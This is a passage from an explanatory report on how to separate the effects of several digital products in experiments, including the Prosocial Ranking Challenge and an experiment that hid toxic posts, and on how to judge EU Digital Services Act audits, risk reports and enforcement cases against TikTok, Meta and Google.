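Even without these complications, it is hard to divide an effect between products. Let *a* be 1 if a person's feed contains magnesium videos and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be 1 if she has an AI assistant and 0 if she does not. *Y*(*a*,*b*) is her outcome under each combination. Here the outcome is how strongly she believes, from 0 to 100, that magnesium helps people sleep. Researchers assign people to the four combinations at random and compare the averages. These numbers are invented:

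| | No assistant (*b* = 0) | Assistant (*b* = 1) | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No videos (*a* = 0) | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| Videos (*a* = 1) | 44 | 52 | +8 |
| Effect of the videos | +4 | +10 | |

The main effect of a product is the average of its effects with and without the other product:

- **Feed:** ½[*Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0)] + ½[*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] = ½(4 + 10) = 7
- **Assistant:** ½[*Y*(0,1) − *Y*(0,0)] + ½[*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0)] = ½(2 + 8) = 5

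The interaction is the amount by which one product changes the effect of the other:

[*Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,1)] − [*Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0)] = 10 − 4 = 6

An interaction like this could arise if people who have seen the videos ask the assistant more leading questions.

Together, the two products raise belief by 12 points, from 40 to 52. When people have both, removing the videos lowers belief by 10 points and removing the assistant lowers it by 8. These add up to 18, more than the whole effect, because both include the 6-point interaction. The companies might prefer to cite each product's effect alone, 4 points for the feed and 2 for the assistant, which leaves the other 6 unexplained. The main effects add up to 12 only because the formula splits the interaction equally between the products, a convention that no experiment can show to be fair.

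In the table, taking the videos away from a person who uses only them should move her from 44 to 40. If she switches to the assistant, she ends up at 42, so the measured effect is half as large. When the products share a model, an update may change both at once, and the auditor then sees only the values for neither product (40) and both (52).

Interactions are also much harder to detect than main effects. Suppose *N* people are split into four equal groups and the outcome has a variance of σ² among people. Each group has *N*/4 members, so its average has a variance of 4σ²/*N*. A main effect adds two of the four averages, subtracts the other two and halves the result. Halving divides the variance by four:

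¼ × (4 × 4σ²/*N*) = 4σ²/*N*

The interaction also adds two averages and subtracts two, but without the halving:

4 × 4σ²/*N* = 16σ²/*N*

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, and it takes four times as many people to detect an interaction as a main effect of the same size. For an 80% chance of detection and no baseline measure, the totals are:

| Effect to detect | People in all four groups together |
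|---|---|
| Main effect of 0.12 SD | About 2,180 |
| Interaction of 0.12 SD | About 8,700 |
| Interaction of 0.06 SD | About 34,800 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. If a feed has a main effect of 0.12 SD, an interaction of 0.12 means that the feed's effect triples, from 0.06 without the assistant to 0.18 with it. An interaction of 0.06 means a smaller rise, from 0.09 to 0.15.

The woman's five products have 32 possible combinations and ten pairs. A sample of 2,180 would still be enough to estimate each product's main effect, because every participant contributes to all five estimates. Researchers would need about 14,800 people to test all ten pairs for interactions of 0.12 SD while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, and those people would have to be willing to have five products switched on or off for them.

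### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the most ambitious experiment so far to alter several products for the same people. Stray and colleagues held a competition for feed-ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents, then tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own. A browser extension applied them to the desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election. Each participant in the treatment groups saw feeds ranked by the same new algorithm on all three platforms, while the control group saw the platforms' own rankings.

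The researchers approached more than 250,000 people. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and qualified for the analysis. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the dropout rate did not differ detectably between groups. Recruitment cost over $400,000, and the researchers say it "essentially saturated" the consumer research industry for a few weeks.

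Below, a negative number for polarization means less hostility between parties. An asterisk marks an effect that is significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
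| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
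| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | | −0.027* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The overall fall in polarization is small, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.003 to 0.051 SD. The polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it. The gap in warmth between the parties fell by 1.5 points from about 40, which is not quite significant by itself. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the experiment had too little statistical power to tell the rankings apart. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD). Their wellbeing, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not detectably change.

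The overall figures for minutes, including the rise of 0.32 minutes on X, need more caution. They are almost identical to Stray and colleagues' separate estimates for the first two rankings combined, while averaging the results for all five rankings gives a rise on X of only about 0.13 minutes. This is probably because the combined analysis dates the control group's treatment period from the start of those two rankings, a month before the other three began, which would leave those three with few controls for comparison. The rise on X is real for some rankings, but the overall figure is a doubtful summary of all five.

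### Why the experiment cannot single out a platform

For each ranking, Stray and colleagues tested two of the eight possible combinations, altering either all three platforms or none, so they measured only the joint effect of the three changes. The 0.027 fall in polarization might have come entirely from Facebook, or the changes to Facebook and Reddit might together have reduced polarization by 0.04 while the change to X increased it by 0.013.

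The minutes have the same problem, even though the extension recorded them for each platform. People may have spent longer on X because they preferred its new ranking, or because they liked the new Facebook less and went to X instead. Prosocial Ranking Challenge says of the pattern across platforms, "No, we don't know why". Stray and colleagues conclude from the rise on X that a platform can rank posts more constructively without users necessarily spending less time on it, but that conclusion holds only if the change to X itself caused the rise.

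The existing data could help show whether changes to Facebook led people to spend more time on X. Three of the rankings started on X and Reddit on 5 or 6 October 2024 but did not reach Facebook until 21 October. If time on X rose compared with the control group during those two weeks, changes to Facebook cannot have caused the rise. The same comparison would not work for polarization, because the next full survey did not begin until 29 October.

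A new experiment could assign all eight combinations at random. If the three platforms contributed equally to the combined effect of 0.027 SD, each would account for 0.009 SD. Detecting a main effect that small would take about 387,000 people, or about 139,000 with a baseline survey that correlates at 0.8 with the final one. Outsiders could not recruit that many, since getting 9,386 participants already strained a whole industry.

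Altering all three platforms together does show roughly what might happen if a law made every platform change its ranking, which may be what a regulator wants to know. It also makes it harder for participants to switch to an unaltered feed, although they could still find one on their phones.

### Hiding toxic posts on the same platforms

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) also altered Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, using an extension that hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of people would call toxic. They enrolled 1,394 Americans in two waves, one before the 2024 election and one in mid-2025. The main analysis covers the 664 who used the platforms with the extension and answered a survey six weeks later. Toxic material made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treated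 group saw.

Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the treated group compared with the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points.

The extension hid random posts for half of the control group, at a roughly similar rate. This did not worsen symptoms, so seeing fewer posts in general is an unlikely explanation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that hostile posts also tell people what their friends and political allies are arguing about, and that losing them leaves people feeling cut off. Loneliness did rise by 0.34 SD, but that estimate comes from only about 170 people. Adding data from the first wave lowers it to 0.21 SD.

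The effect seemed to differ by platform. It was 0.17 SD for people who mostly used Facebook, 0.21 SD for those who mostly used X and 0.01 SD for those who mostly used Reddit. But people were not randomly assigned to platforms, and those who prefer Reddit may react differently to losing toxic posts anywhere, so this does not show that hiding toxic posts on Reddit is harmless.

One of the rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge moved toxic posts down on the same three platforms and had no detectable effect on wellbeing (0.003 SD, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). The teams overlapped and shared much of their technology, so different software is unlikely to explain the conflict. It could arise because people can still find posts that have been moved down, or because one study's questionnaire covered general wellbeing and the other's covered clinical symptoms. The smaller study may also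 exaggerate the effect because of the winner's curse, since it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 0.14 SD.

The finding needs to be replicated before a regulator relies on it. Even if it holds up, it would not justify abandoning moderation, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues stress, because they did not measure how toxic posts affect their targets.

The researchers also looked for signs of switching. Participants did not report moving to their phones, but the researchers did not track what they did on other websites. In an earlier experiment with a similar extension, hiding toxic posts led people to spend 2.4 more minutes a day on other social sites that the researchers classed as less toxic. Those sites included Instagram and TikTok, which are not necessarily better for mood. But quitting Instagram entirely improved people's emotional state by only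 0.041 SD, so a couple of extra minutes there could hardly explain a change of 0.15 SD.

### Which product, which feature or which step in the model

People can mean three different things when they ask what explains an effect:

| Question | Possible answer for the magnesium | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which product? | The search engine | Random assignment of each product separately, with a record of what people used instead |
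| Which feature? | The summary's place at the top of the page | Random changes to that feature while the rest of the product stays the same |
| Which step inside the model? | An internal signal that makes the model sound more certain | A change to that signal, followed by tests of whether the answers and then the users' beliefs change |

"Screen time", a common measure in this research, cannot be used to answer any of these questions because it adds together every product and every way of using it. CFG overstates the problem when it argues that such a measure makes a small average effect "a mathematical inevitability", whether or not some users suffer serious harm. A product that badly harmed most of its users would produce a large average effect. But even if screen time had a large effect, an auditor could not tell from it whether to examine Instagram or a chatbot.

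An experiment can isolate the effect of a feature without identifying which product caused it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's experiment included a group of users who had posts hidden at random, which helped separate the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing posts in general, on all three platforms at once. Stray's team similarly tested two "bridging" rankings that differed mainly in whether they moved toxic posts down. The ranking that moved them down reduced polarization more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

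To test a step inside a model, researchers must be able to change it, as Kirk's team did with Llama. Outsiders cannot change X's ranking model because it is unpublished. Finding the step also does not show that it matters to users, since the warmer versions of Llama had no detectable effect on people's emotional health.

A chatbot's explanation of why it recommended magnesium may not describe the calculation behind the recommendation, because the chatbot generates the explanation in the same way as any other answer. An auditor can test the stated reason. If the chatbot cites the user's insomnia, the auditor can remove the insomnia from the prompt and send both versions several hundred times. If the chatbot recommends magnesium just as often without it, insomnia was not the reason. Even a correct explanation would cover only the chatbot's answer, not the woman's purchase.

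A company knows far more, but mostly about its own product. Its A/B tests can show that a new button keeps people on its app for two more minutes a day, but not whether those minutes came from a rival app or from sleep. Meta's logs could show when people had left Instagram, but the researchers needed records from participants' phones to learn where they had gone.

Companies also have an interest in the answer. CFG says platforms point to inconclusive research in court while withholding data that could settle the question. If a company cites an internal test as proof that its product is harmless, an auditor should ask for the full design, every outcome measured, and what people in the test used instead of the product.

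## Judging the audits and risk reports that regulators require

In the EU, one outsider can demand a company's internal tests as a legal right: the auditor that every very large service must hire each year. The audit is the third step in a yearly cycle under the DSA:

1. **Risk assessment (Article 34).** At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on risks, the company identifies the systemic risks of its service and rates how severe and probable they are. It must consider how its recommender system influences them.
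2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** The company takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.
3. **Audit (Article 37).** The company pays an independent firm to check whether it has met its DSA obligations. If the verdict is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.
4. **Publication (Article 42).** Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company publishes it with the risk assessment and the list of measures. It may remove confidential information from the public versions but must send regulators the full ones.

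The information in these reports is always old by the time the public sees it. The first audits covered August 2023 to June 2024 and came out in the last quarter of 2024, more than a year after the earliest events in them.

### What the auditor tests

The company must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. In its explanation of them, the Commission says that the company must hand over certain information before the auditor designs its methods, and that the auditor must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance. In auditing, this means high but not absolute confidence.

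The auditor gives each obligation one of three verdicts, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database: "positive" (the company complies), "positive with comments" (it complies but could improve) or "negative" (it does not comply). A single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative, so a company with a faulty advertising archive can get the same overall opinion as one that fails to protect children. The verdicts on individual articles are more informative.

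*Beyond the Checkbox* compares four audits from the first round, three by the accounting firm EY and one by its competitor KPMG. The firms followed a general standard for checks of anything other than past financial accounts. It lets auditors inspect documents and samples of code, watch a procedure, question managers, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves. The auditors applied it to the same three obligations in very different ways:

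| Obligation | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the feed ranks content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system over the whole period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because the Commission was already investigating |
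| Target no ads by sensitive data such as health | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Noted that advertisers are responsible by contract | Tested whether the system blocks banned keywords |

KPMG, which audited TikTok, was the most open about what it could not establish, and it gave TikTok negative conclusions on those points. The auditors of YouTube and Meta faced similar difficulties but gave positive conclusions. Someone who compared only the verdicts would think TikTok was the worst of the three companies, but the difference may simply reflect KPMG's openness.

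The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Auditors may also have improved since 2024.

### Generative AI in the 2026 reports

Most companies treated AI as an emerging threat in their 2025 risk assessments. A year later, their assessments of all kinds of harm discuss generative AI, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Scott and Jahangir searched the reports with an AI tool that matches exact words, so they may have missed passages that use other terms. Some companies had also not published their reports by 1 December.

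Google added risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and self-harm, and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Listing these risks does not oblige Google to run trials like the chatbot trials described earlier, which studied loneliness and dependence.

X is under investigation over whether its chatbot Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent. In its assessment, X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but it treated the risk as coming mostly from images made elsewhere. If Grok made such images, that is a serious omission, because Article 34 covers risks from the design of a company's own service, and X can change that design directly.

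TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the AI-made content on the platform. TikTok would have labelled 95% of such videos if users had posted 80 million, but only 25% if they had posted 300 million.

The clearest conflict between a company and its auditor concerned Pornhub, which again refused to verify ages across its whole site. It argued that age checks would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, which Pornhub pays to audit it, rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, though an auditor cannot make a company change.

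### Why the reports do not show whether users are safer

These documents compare what a company does with what the DSA requires. Scott and Jahangir stress that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) closely examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, which shows how a company can complete every step without measuring any effect on users.

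TikTok acknowledges in the report that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm wellbeing even if each video is within its rules. It calls this risk "Concentrated Content" and rates it only as part of a group, "Online Engagement Risks", which includes others such as dangerous challenges and extended use. It rates the group's severity as medium-high and harm as likely, and concludes that its measures reduce the risk from medium-high to medium.

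TikTok's main measure against repetition is "dispersion", in which its software avoids recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. TikTok does not state how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence for the lower rating, it cites removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok has no reason to remove. As Isola points out, removals therefore don't show whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by what happens to their feeds.

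TikTok may have better evidence internally. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to that review, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

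One death in the control group is not enough to establish that the missing protection caused it. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show whether the protection worked. On a service with 45 million users, a control group of one-tenth would have 4.5 million people, far more than the 235,000 per group needed to detect a doubling of a one-in-10,000 harm. Withholding a safety feature from people without telling them is hard to defend, and withholding the results from an auditor who asks for them is even harder to defend.

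### Complaints about the audits, and the case for them

The most obvious complaint is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. The DSA bars the auditor from selling the company related services in the year before or after the audit, auditing it for more than ten years in a row, or accepting a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year. *Beyond the Checkbox* mentions alternatives that have received little attention: rotating audit firms, publicly funded auditors, and auditors whose job is to find faults.

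A second complaint is that the standards are vague. The rules require evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable, but set no threshold for how much is enough. Auditors may also rely on information from the system they are checking. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites a study in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that explanations appeared would have passed these explanations.

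Critics also object that auditors check controls at a single point in time, as they would in a company's accounting system. A payment rule that works in March will probably still work in April, but a feed can change in that time because it learns from new data and the company keeps adjusting it.

The reports can also become routine. In December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission believes that Meta identified this risk but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports.

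Conventional audits are still useful because an auditor with access to staff and documents can find out whether a company trains its moderators, secures its data or has anyone responsible for child safety, which scripted accounts cannot show. *Beyond the Checkbox* therefore proposes keeping these audits and adding behavioural tests. It also warns that very rigid standards would not suit every platform or keep up with changes in algorithms.

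Requiring companies to write risk assessments also lets regulators punish them for poor ones. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for a campaign group, describes how the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that its risk assessment relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining Temu's own service. This makes the reports useful to regulators, but it does not help a parent who wants to know whether an app is safe.

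### Testing with scenarios

*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes that auditors test how a platform behaves towards different kinds of users, much as the researchers did who tested TikTok's advertising to minors. Its worked example asks whether a platform targets ads at minors based on profiling:

1. **Set the question.** Does the platform show minors fewer personalised ads than adults?
2. **Write the scenarios.** The auditor creates one set of users aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25. Both sets have the same mix of interests, genders and EU locations.
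3. **Build a history.** Each account searches for videos on its topic and watches them.
4. **Run the accounts.** A program uses each account for up to an hour a day over, for example, 20 days, and records everything the platform shows.
5. **Count the personalised ads.** These are the ads that match an account's interest.
6. **Decide and report.** If minors do not get significantly fewer personalised ads than adults, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling them.

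The method has advantages over inspecting a settings page. It tests what the platform does over several weeks, auditors can use the same measure on different platforms, and a regulator could rerun the test after the company promises a change.

The decision rule in the last step needs fixing, however, because an auditor who uses a small sample would find almost every platform in violation. Suppose 6 of 20 ads shown to minors match their interests, compared with 10 of 20 for adults. The gap of 20 percentage points is only 1.3 standard errors, so it is not significant and the auditor finds the platform in violation. If the counts are 60 of 200 for minors and 100 of 200 for adults, the gap is 4.2 standard errors and the auditor clears the platform, although the percentages are the same.

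Comparing minors with adults is also the wrong test, because the law bans profiled ads to minors altogether. If only 5% of ads would match a minor's interest by chance, a 30% match rate is strong evidence of targeting, however many matching ads adults receive. It would be better to compare minors with different interests, as the TikTok researchers did, and to decide beforehand how large a gap counts as a breach.

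*Beyond the Checkbox* also acknowledges that auditors need separate software for each platform, that their simulated users behave artificially, and that other teams often cannot reproduce the results. A scenario audit, like every test with scripted accounts, measures only exposure.

### How the Commission investigated TikTok's design

Regulators can investigate a platform themselves rather than rely on the company's auditor. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, breaches the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), investigators analysed TikTok's risk reports and its internal data and documents, sent it several requests for information, reviewed scientific research, and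 interviewed experts in fields such as behavioural addiction.

The European Commission concluded that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took too much time and skill to set up. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

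The claim that TikTok ignored relevant data is easier to prove, because investigators could compare the company's records with its assessment. The claim that endless new videos put people's brains into "autopilot mode" relies on outside research, and the Commission does not list an experiment on TikTok's users among its evidence. It may not need one, because Articles 34 and 35 require companies to assess and reduce risks. TikTok could have broken the law by failing to assess the risks of infinite scroll properly, even if the feature does little harm.

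In November the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time about the recommender system. Investigators examined about 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. According to Martin, they chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, to study the effect of repetition. They found dispersion ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. An official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm.

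This is much closer to a scenario audit than to a review of documents, and it tested the measure that TikTok had relied on for its lower risk rating. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. Volkswagen's diesel cars showed that this is a good reason, but outside researchers cannot check how many accounts the investigators used or what they compared those accounts with. TikTok can examine the evidence and has called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

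The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want. This may or may not improve their wellbeing, and experiments with feeds have had surprising results. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team hid toxic posts, for example, symptoms of anxiety and depression seemed to rise. TikTok could introduce the new ranking for a random group of users first and let independent researchers compare the outcomes.

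In July the European Commission reached similar findings against Meta (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The legal basis may be the weakest part of these cases. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) objects that the DSA neither defines addictive design nor mentions infinite scroll or autoplay, so companies could not have known they had to switch these features off. The Commission could have issued guidelines on such risks first, but did not.

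According to the same article, the Commission took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings against X to a decision. At that pace, TikTok would get a decision on addictive design in about July 2027 and one on its recommender system in April 2028, not counting any appeals. TikTok could avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes, which Peers likens to a settlement.

### Italy's referral and the American inquiry

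National regulators can also ask the Commission to act. Pollina (2026), in *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, reports that Italy's media regulator, AGCOM, referred Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode to the Commission in April 2026 after newspaper publishers complained. The publishers say that the summaries keep readers from their sites, which threatens smaller outlets most, and contain false statements that users cannot easily check. AGCOM asked the Commission to assess whether Google had breached its duties on systemic risks, media pluralism and algorithmic transparency.

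Agarwal and Sen's experiment supports the part of this complaint about lost clicks. But its participants were American, and fewer clicks do not by themselves show that there are fewer news outlets or that readers see a narrower range of views. The Commission could order Google to provide results from its own tests in Italy, broken down by size of publisher.

The United States has no yearly cycle like the DSA's, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement.

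The FTC chose these companies because of what their chatbots do, so it did not have to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine. It could also put the same questions to all seven and compare their answers. But it asked about the companies' own measurements, and a company that never followed its young users over time has no long-term results to report. The inquiry is also a single study and does not require the companies to publish a new assessment every year.

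### Effects that fall between services

The DSA's risk duties cover one service at a time, as do its rules on data access. The risk duties do not require anyone to assess the mail program or the smart glasses that the woman used before she bought magnesium, or the combined effect of all five products.

Each company could write an honest report and still miss much of the effect. In the invented example of the videos and the assistant, half of the rise in belief came from combining the two, so separate assessments would miss that half. The DSA lets companies cooperate on reducing risks. The national regulators and the Commission also publish a yearly overview of the most prominent risks, but an overview compiled from separate reports cannot show an interaction that nobody measured.

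Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies to smart glasses and mail programs as well as to the largest platforms, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

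The ban covers manipulative techniques only if the system impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is close to researchers' definition of an effect, and just as hard to prove. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Persuading someone to buy a bottle of magnesium they don't need would be unlikely to qualify. So would slightly shifting the opinions of millions of people, unless a regulator could show that the shift led to significant harm. The ban also does not require companies to commission yearly audits.

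Another part of the AI Act comes closer to covering several products at once. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes harmful manipulation among them. An assessment of Gemini could in principle cover both Google's chatbot and its AI Overviews, but it would not cover another company's feed, and Meta declined to sign the code. According to an introductory passage in the Act, when a model is built into a very large service, meeting the DSA's risk duties should normally count as meeting the corresponding duties for the model, which leads back to one report per service.

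The AI Act therefore narrows the gap for products that the DSA does not cover, but barely narrows it for effects that several products cause together. A regulator could close the remaining gap by commissioning a study that follows the same consenting people across services, and by ordering each company to supply its records on the participants.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

| Question | What to look for | Reason for doubt |
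|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor? | The firm's name, its other work for the company and how many years it has done the audit | The company can replace the firm after a bad verdict |
| What did the auditor test itself? | Its own accounts, prompts or data analysis, with sample sizes | It mostly read policies and interviewed managers |
| Did anyone test the effect on real users? | A comparison group, and outcomes such as sleep, mood or beliefs | The evidence consists of removals, labels or the number of people who switched on a tool |
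| What period and version does the verdict cover? | Dates, and a list of major changes to the algorithm | One check stands for a whole year |
| What did the company withhold? | Blacked-out passages, missing annexes and obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion | The method or the key figures are confidential |
| What would have counted as failure? | A threshold set before the test, such as the largest acceptable share of repetitive videos | No possible result would have led to a negative verdict |
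| What happened after last year's criticism? | The company's reply to each recommendation, and a new test | The same risk returns with the same rating and the same measures |
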